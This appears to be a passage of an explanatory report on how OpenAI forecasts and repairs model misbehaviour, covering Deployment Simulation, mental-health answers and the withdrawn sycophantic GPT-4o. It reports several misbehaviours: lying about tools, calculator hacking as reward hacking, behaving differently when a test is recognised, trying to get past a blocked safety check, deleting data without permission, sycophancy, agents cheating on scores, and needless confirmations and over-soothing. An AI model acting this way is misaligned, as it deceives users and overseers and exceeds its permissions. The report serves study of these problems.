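The team studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 were kinds of harmful or forbidden content, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking served as the judge and labelled only the last answer in each conversation.

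Ordinary conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every traditional test. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the traditional tests from obvious cues such as exam-style wording.

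### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. In the categories that the Production Benchmarks also cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the Production Benchmarks did so in 7 (54%), about the same as chance.

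Three of the benchmarks' six misses concerned extremism. All four models had passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change. But the rate in production rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. There were only 13 cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the benchmarks in 16.

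Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
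| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation had predicted almost exactly that increase. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

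But the simulation did not outperform a much simpler method, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as in the previous release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which favoured the simpler method. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful for categories whose rates have changed substantially, but a developer does not know in advance which ones those will be.

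The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, earning a high reward in training in a way the designers did not intend. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

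Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect by having it write new answers to users in recorded GPT-5 conversations, and the automatic search found the fault in those answers. The search could not have found it in GPT-5's own answers, because the fault arose with GPT-5.1. However, this was a single, fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

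The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. They improved the simulation after the model came out and registered the final forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake had favoured the simulation, so correcting it weakened their result.

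### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different questions, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Since these contained the questions people had actually asked GPT-5.4, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated conditions. To measure the effect of the questions, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers to its own users with its simulated answers to GPT-5.2's users.

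Failing to reproduce ChatGPT's conditions exactly caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect reproduction, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the production system, and they have since fixed it. Differences in the questions mattered less, and using more recent conversations might reduce them further. But these models followed one another within months. A new feature that changed what people use ChatGPT for could make forecasts from old conversations much less accurate.

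The comparison cannot detect a third source of error, which is the judge. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for hate, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate although both numbers are wrong. The judge also reads the model's written reasoning to decide whether the model meant to deceive. If future models reveal less in that reasoning, the deception counts could fall even if behaviour does not improve.

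Tools are difficult to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems, where it might delete files or leak data. Instead, another language model generates the output for each command. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool outputs and read-only access to some services. A judge was then given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without these aids.

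OpenAI used this form of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing Astra. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI therefore compared only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. That comparison could not exclude runs in which a model noticed the test without mentioning it.

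By July 2026, OpenAI was routinely using Deployment Simulation in its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted forbidden sexual content in about 0.07% of answers, 40% more than for GPT-5.5, and found no calculator hacking. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as deception.

Yet OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. In April it estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's answers would break the harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a simulation of both models showed no significant difference between them in that category, so most of the apparent fall must come from changes in the measurement. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks, but the fifth step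 is still missing for GPT-5.5.

### Testing with public conversations

Because outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's private logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats without identifying details. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response in 100,000 of these conversations.

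The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for deception and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

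*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where WildChat falls short. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks as in the rest. WildChat is therefore a reasonable source for ordinary chat but a poor one for coding agents. Even so, WildChat conversations more than a year older than GPT-5.1 elicited calculator hacking from the model at roughly the real rate.

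### Failures too rare to sample

Even perfect forecasts from a random sample would miss the rarest failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a developer simulates 1 million. The chance that one conversation avoids the failure is $1-10^{-7}$, so the chance that the sample contains at least one failure is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095$$

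If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer who samples one million has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. In general, the number needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the failure rate. Sheahan and Carroll's samples of 100,000 conversations therefore had a 95% chance of including a failure only if its rate was at least about 0.003%. Yet a service with a billion conversations a week would produce the one-in-10-million failure about 100 times each week.

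One appearance may not be enough to find a new fault either, because the automatic search can miss it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new fault that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. To be almost certain of appearing that often in a given sample, a fault has to occur about 20 times on average, a rate of about 0.003%. They found no new fault above that rate, but there could be rarer ones. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

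A developer can find rarer failures by sampling more heavily from the kinds of conversation where they are likely to occur. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of traffic. It then occurs in one in 100,000 of those conversations, so a sample of a million would contain about 10 cases. The developer would multiply the rate in that sample by 1% to get the rate for all traffic. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of correction for future work. The developer has to know which conversations to sample, however, and a failure that depends on a new feature may not appear in old conversations. For the rarest and most serious failures, developers still need hard cases and red-teaming.

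### Keeping test examples out of training

Once a model has trained on a test question, its answer is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. If the question about the fever syrup appears in training with a good answer, the next version may learn to ask for the strength of that syrup and still guess the strength of an antibiotic. The fault would then appear fixed on the test, but most parents who asked about a medicine would notice no difference.

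A developer should therefore divide its failure examples into training and test sets before training, and keep all variants of an example in the same set. If the training set contains the question about 150 mg and the test set contains the same question about 180 mg, the model has already trained on nearly the same question. Conversations used for Deployment Simulation need the same care, because OpenAI may train on them too.

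OpenAI took several such precautions with Astra. Automated attackers wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak test, and half of them came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also wrote some tests after training had finished. In one, a safety check has just blocked one of the model's commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra in none.

Old public tests are harder to keep out of training data. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, scored 81.7%, but OpenAI suspects that some of those vulnerabilities appeared in its training data. On an internal version that uses only recently disclosed vulnerabilities, the model succeeded 5.5% of the time. Harder problems or stricter scoring may explain part of that gap.

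A test can also lose its value even if none of its examples enter the training data. A developer that tries 20 versions and releases the one with the highest score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose all 20 are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be almost two points above the version's true level on average. The developer therefore needs a separate set of examples, not used to choose the version, to measure how good it is.

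## ChatGPT and mental health conversations: one full improvement cycle

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was giving fewer unwanted answers in conversations where a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, talks about suicide or self-harm, or has grown emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process in which the company defines the problem, measures it, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and the product, and measures again.

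User complaints are little help here, because someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts may be grateful to a chatbot that agrees. OpenAI therefore had to define a bad answer itself and then look for examples.

### What prompted the work

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI does not present the October update as a response to the lawsuit. It says it had already announced work on better tests for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that summer.

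On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days, which included parental controls and routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By the end of the month, the company was testing the routing. Responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing let OpenAI change the answers people received before it had finished retraining the default model, which it replaced on October 3.

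### Defining a bad answer

For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing the features of such conversations and of good and bad answers. It chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not write a separate guide for depression because the work on suicide already covered its most acute form. The guide to emotional reliance has to distinguish healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that harms a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is probably the hardest of the three distinctions to make.

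OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to make explicit that a model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

One published example shows the behaviour OpenAI wanted. A frightened user writes that aircraft are hovering over the house and inserting thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers calming exercises and suggests people to talk to, including a mental health professional.

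### Estimating how often it happens

OpenAI estimated how many users and messages showed each sign.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For every 100 million weekly users, that means about 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in each of the others, with some people in more than one.

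These figures are rough because small measurement errors can greatly distort estimates of rare events. If 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches them all but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest will flag about 200. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. It does not publish the detector's error rates, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

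The table shows how many people and messages need a careful answer, but not how many answers were bad. OpenAI's announcement gives only percentage reductions in bad answers.

### What the clinicians did

OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to this work. The table matches their tasks to the stages of the loop.

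| Clinicians' work | Stage | Use that OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on the approach and the areas of focus | Diagnosis | Checking OpenAI's definitions and policies |
| Writing ideal responses to prompts | Repair or testing | None specified |
| Analysing model responses | Diagnosis or testing | None specified |
| Helping to produce targeted evaluations | Testing | Internal tests, including tests of new models before release |
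| Rating answers from different models | Testing | Comparing the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o |

OpenAI says that it post-trained the model, but not whether it used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The ideal responses would suit fine-tuning, though a team could also grade the model's answers against them. The ratings could have supplied comparisons for a reward model, which would make this a case of RLHF, but OpenAI reports them only as test results. The October update was therefore a deployment feedback loop, but whether it included RLHF is not public. A year later, OpenAI was no more specific about GPT-6 Astra, which it says it taught to respond appropriately to signs of mental health challenges.

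Two clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. InstructGPT's labellers, who had no clinical training and were choosing the better of two answers, agreed about as often. How much of the clinicians' agreement could be due to chance depends on how many answers they approved. Two people who each approve half the answers at random will agree on 50% of them, but if they each approve 80%, they will agree on 68%. OpenAI describes the agreement as "fair" and does not give the approval rate.

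Such disagreement among clinicians can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician's verdict is wrong at random 15% of the time, so that two of them agree on 74.5% of answers. If the true share of undesired answers fell from 40% to 10%, the measured share would fall from 43% to 22%, a relative drop of 49% instead of 75%. But much of the disagreement may not be error, because clinicians differ about what a person in crisis should hear, and averaging more opinions would not settle that.

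### Three ways of measuring the result

OpenAI changed the product as well as the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, routed sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

| | Hard tests scored by AI judges: acceptable answers | Clinicians' ratings in hard conversations: undesired answers | Production traffic: answers that fell short |
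|---|---|---|---|
| New GPT-5 compared with | August version of GPT-5 | GPT-4o | August version of GPT-5 |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% before, 92% after | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% before, 91% after | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% before, 97% after | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer |

The change was largest on the hard tests, where the share of failures on psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%. OpenAI had the August model write new answers for the new tests, but these tests, like the rest of the Production Benchmarks, came from earlier models' failures, so they probably still favour the newer model. The AI judges also scored answers against the same taxonomies OpenAI used to train the model.

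Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 answers, using their own judgement rather than criteria OpenAI had written in advance, and found a smaller improvement. Their published comparison is with GPT-4o, so some of the gain may come from the launch of GPT-5 in August rather than the October update. OpenAI also gives only the relative change, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 30.5% of answers or from 5% to about 3%.

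The traffic estimates come closest to measuring what users experienced, but they depend on the detector, whose error rates are undisclosed. The self-harm figure also covers a period in which OpenAI introduced other safeguards along with the new model, so it cannot isolate the effect of the retraining.

OpenAI also checked whether the change had made the model worse in other areas. Scores improved in 10 of the 11 older categories of forbidden content and fell in one, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The change may have slightly reduced factual accuracy, although differences this small could have other causes.

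### When tests and traffic disagree

OpenAI released the next model within weeks. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares results on the hard tests with early measurements from A/B tests, in which some users receive the new model and others the old one. For mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the hard test and slightly better with real users. For emotional reliance, it did slightly worse on both. GPT-5.1 Thinking also did worse on the emotional reliance test but better with real users. That improvement was the only result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence.

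Some disagreement is expected because the two methods sample different situations. Few real conversations resemble those in the hard tests, which are typically very long and contain replies in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. The new model has to depart from those replies even though they are presented as its own.

The A/B tests have the opposite weakness: they contain very few relevant cases. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a trial covering a million messages would include about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. If the old model answered five of those badly and the new one three, nobody could tell whether the new model was better. OpenAI therefore keeps measuring after launch.

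### Simulated conversations

By March 2026 the first tests no longer distinguished between models. The October model had already scored 97.6% on emotional reliance, leaving little room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced a replacement, in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and tries to draw out bad answers. Each message depends on what the model has just written, so two models can end up in different conversations. OpenAI removed mental health and emotional reliance from the table of fixed tests but kept a fixed self-harm test alongside the new one.

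The scoring also changed. AI judges now grade every answer in a conversation instead of only the last one, and the score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policies. The table gives the scores from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the models that ChatGPT received on August 6. Luna is smaller than Sol.

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
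|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Scores on the mental health test are close to the maximum again. Only the self-harm test still shows large differences, and GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on it than the model it replaced. Gains from one model's post-training evidently do not automatically carry over to the next. The slower reasoning models had a similar setback in April, when OpenAI reported a self-harm score of 93.7% for GPT-5.5, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

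Scores per answer may make such a drop look smaller than it is. If every conversation contained ten answers and violations occurred independently, a score of 96.7% per answer would leave about 71% of conversations without a violation, while 90.1% would leave about 35%. The real shares are probably higher, because a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, which concentrates violations in fewer conversations. OpenAI does not publish a score per conversation.

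OpenAI released Sol anyway. The company had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in its trials with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. It had given almost the same explanation in March, when GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on both self-harm tests. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the trials may well reflect ordinary use accurately. But a small trial can easily miss the rare conversations that matter most.

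In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated tests. Comparisons across system cards need caution, however. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on self-harm in its own card but 81.6% in the August card. OpenAI notes that its datasets, graders and policies change, and that later figures for older models may come from updated versions of those models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives a separate estimate for ordinary traffic, made with an early form of Deployment Simulation. It estimates that GPT-5.4 Thinking would break the mental health policy in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers (5.4 for GPT-5.2 Thinking), the self-harm policy in 2.7 (3.6) and the emotional reliance policy in 9.6 (16.2). Most of those 100,000 answers concern recipes, code or homework, so the rates do not measure how often a person in crisis gets a bad answer.

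### Risk that builds up across conversations

Each simulated test covers a single conversation, but a person's situation may become clear only over several. In 2026, OpenAI added what it calls safety summaries, which carry signs of possible self-harm or harm to others from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI found in internal testing that answers in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them.

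Astra's tests include conversations in which no single message reveals harmful intent. OpenAI ran the tests with and without this kind of context and reports that adding it led to significant gains on all of them. Like routing, the summaries change what ChatGPT does without changing the model's weights.

### Too much concern

A model can also treat people as fragile when they are not. Data Phoenix, a technology site, reports that users disliked GPT-5.2's tendency to tell them to take a breath or that they were "not broken", and that some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI used this feedback for GPT-5.3 Instant, which makes fewer assumptions about users' emotional states. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark tests are unlikely to reveal such problems. A test that counts only policy violations, for example, would not catch a needlessly soothing answer.

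No source shows that the October repair caused this habit, but results from the next version suggest a trade-off. The Decoder noted that GPT-5.3 Instant gave fewer unnecessary warnings but did worse than its predecessor on tests of forbidden content. Its self-harm scores were among those that fell. In OpenAI's health tests, it was also worse at handling emergencies, especially at judging when to ask for more information before referring someone for care.

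### Outside criticism

Platformer, a technology newsletter, read the clinicians' results as a sign that OpenAI still needed to improve, and pointed out that the experts had disagreed on as many as 29% of answers. It also questioned the remedy of offering a hotline number or suggesting a break, which seems better than nothing but is easy for a user to ignore. OpenAI's scores measure whether ChatGPT gives the right kind of answer, not what happens to the person afterwards.

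City AM's *ChatGPT* called the update "an illusion of care" and argued that the qualities that make the chatbot engaging, such as empathy and willingness to mirror the user, may create risks. This objection is strongest for emotional reliance, because a warm answer can pass every policy check and still give the user another reason to come back.

*Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* (2026) argues that empathy develops over a conversation, but that existing measures treat it as a fixed property that a single exchange can reveal. OpenAI's simulated conversations partly address this concern, although they check for violations rather than empathy.

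The most serious limitation is that OpenAI controls almost every part of the measurement. It wrote the definitions, built the detector and the tests, chose the AI judges and recruited the clinicians, and only it can see the traffic. OpenAI has disclosed several weaknesses, including disagreement among the clinicians and the chance that future figures will not be comparable with past ones. This makes its numbers more believable, but outsiders still cannot check claims such as the 65% reduction.

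### Automating the repair

The slowest part of this cycle is finding a change to training that works, and AI systems may be able to do some of that work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods, try them on small open models and build on whatever scored best. The ten target failures, among them deception and sycophancy, came from public benchmarks rather than deployment records, though the researchers chose ones that a deployed model might plausibly show. For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method outperformed the best human one. However, the humans could not revise their ideas, and the agents' figure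 is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. The team excluded 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This approach depends on having a trustworthy test before work on a fix begins. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and so create false confidence. Such errors are likely in conversations about mental health, since even clinicians disagree about a quarter of the answers.

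## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings as a training reward

Six months before its mental health update, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Its answers pleased users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI had trained the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT.

OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,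 a statement from the same week, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

### How small changes to the reward add up

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine which answers training favours. The April update added a signal based on user ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

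An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a plan to put all their savings into a business that will probably fail. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and an enthusiastic one 0.5, while a new signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the new signal gets 20% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. Another team then proposes a different signal that gives the same scores as the first new one, also with 20% of the weight. Each new signal is harmless alone, so a developer who tests them separately will approve both. With both in use, however, the primary signal keeps only 60% of the weight, and the enthusiastic answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60.

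OpenAI has not published the actual weights of its reward signals, and the changes to memory and data may not have involved reward signals. It also hasn't reported retraining the model without the ratings to isolate their effect. In its short statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It was more careful in its fuller account, dated May 2, saying that ratings can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Ratings are therefore one of several likely causes. They may not have been new to OpenAI's training, since the short statement lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the signals it uses to teach its models.

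### Why the tests approved the update

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small group of users. In such tests, OpenAI compares users' ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they use ChatGPT. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The good A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them, so the result mainly confirmed that the training worked. It couldn't show that the answers were better, because the test relied on the same judgement by the same kind of people as the training did. An independent check would have had to measure something the training did not reward.

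The results of OpenAI's fixed tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as models that mirror the user, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI developed later, might have exposed the flattery by having the new model answer recent conversations.

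The best warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each of OpenAI's candidate models, some of whom said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to good quantitative results than to this vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision. It doesn't say how often its testers dislike the tone of a model that turns out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

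OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce small updates and their known limitations. It had said little about this one because it expected the change to be subtle. In its short statement, OpenAI also said it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

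### Sycophancy in GPT-5

The change to the system prompt was quick, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts affect answers less than post-training does. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It took conversations that resemble real traffic, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal.

On a fixed test with the same kind of conversation, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and its reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of the fast model's answers was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

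Some improvement on the fixed test was to be expected because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score to train the model. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations, but the grader may miss some kinds of sycophancy, which could affect both results. The comparison is with a later GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April version, so it doesn't show how sycophantic that version was.

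### A thumbs-down as a clue or as a reward

OpenAI still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Much depends on how the developer uses them, as with users' moods, which OpenAI uses to find failures but not as a reward. A reviewer who reads the conversation after a thumbs-down can find a wrong dose, an annoying tone, or a user who was angry at a justified refusal, and each calls for a different response. If the developer instead uses the thumbs-down directly as a reward, training makes the next model less likely to write anything similar in all three cases, including the justified refusal.

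| | Thumbs-down used to find failures | Ratings used as a reward | RLHF with hired labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an answer was bad | A reviewer or AI judge who reads the conversation | The user, with one click | A labeller with written guidelines |
| What that person can compare | The answer and whatever followed it | The answer and their own hopes for it | Two or more answers to the same prompt |
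| What training can exploit | Nothing, until someone writes a repair | Anything that makes users click | Anything that labellers tend to overlook or enjoy |

Hired labellers don't have to act on the answers they rate, which is a weakness when only the user knows whether the advice worked. It also helps protect their ratings from bias, because a labeller with no savings in a failing business has less reason to resent a candid reply about it.

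### Who bothers to rate

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If those users, or the answers they rate, are unusual, the ratings will misrepresent what users as a whole think of the answers, a problem known as selection bias.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad. Users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the bad answers and a thumbs-up to 1% of the good ones. That makes 5 thumbs-down and 9 thumbs-up. Of the 14 ratings, 36% are negative, although only 10% of the answers are bad.

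If the developer knew how often people rate bad answers and good ones, it could correct the figure. Dividing the 5 thumbs-down by 5% gives 100 bad answers, and dividing the 9 thumbs-up by 1% gives 900 good ones. But to learn those rates, it would have to check a random sample of answers, and that sample would show the share of bad answers without any ratings.

The same arithmetic can make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the next model is wrong just as often but more cheerful, and users now give a thumbs-up to 2% of its good answers. It gets 18 thumbs-up and still gets 5 thumbs-down, so the negative share falls from 36% to 22% without a single mistake fixed. The ratings are still no worse for finding failures, because each of the 5 thumbs-down in this example identifies a bad answer, though the other 95 bad answers remain hidden.

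### Star ratings and searches at eBay

Researchers had reason to doubt user ratings long before ChatGPT. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied a system that translated eBay product titles from English into Spanish. Users had given about 148,000 ratings, from one to five stars, to the translations of 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

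To check these ratings, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The experts barely agreed with one another either, so stars may be a poor way to judge a product title. Three other experts reviewed 2,000 user ratings and judged 42% of them fair. Users gave one title for bush beans a single star, while experts gave it an average of 4.7. Users may have been rating something other than the translation, such as the photograph, the product or a past delivery.

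The researchers then trained the system in several ways and measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference translation.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system, with no product titles | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Star ratings as rewards, assigned at random | 28.19 |
| Five-star translations as examples to imitate | 34.35 |
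| The same number of translations, chosen at random | 34.16 |
| All rated translations as examples | 34.47 |

Real ratings improved the system no more than random ones did. The system improved a lot when it imitated eBay's existing translations, but whether users had liked those translations made almost no difference. The gain apparently came from examples of how people write product titles.

In another attempt, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the star ratings and used its predictions as part of the reward. The predicted ratings rose but the translations did not improve, because the model predicted high ratings for translations with major faults.

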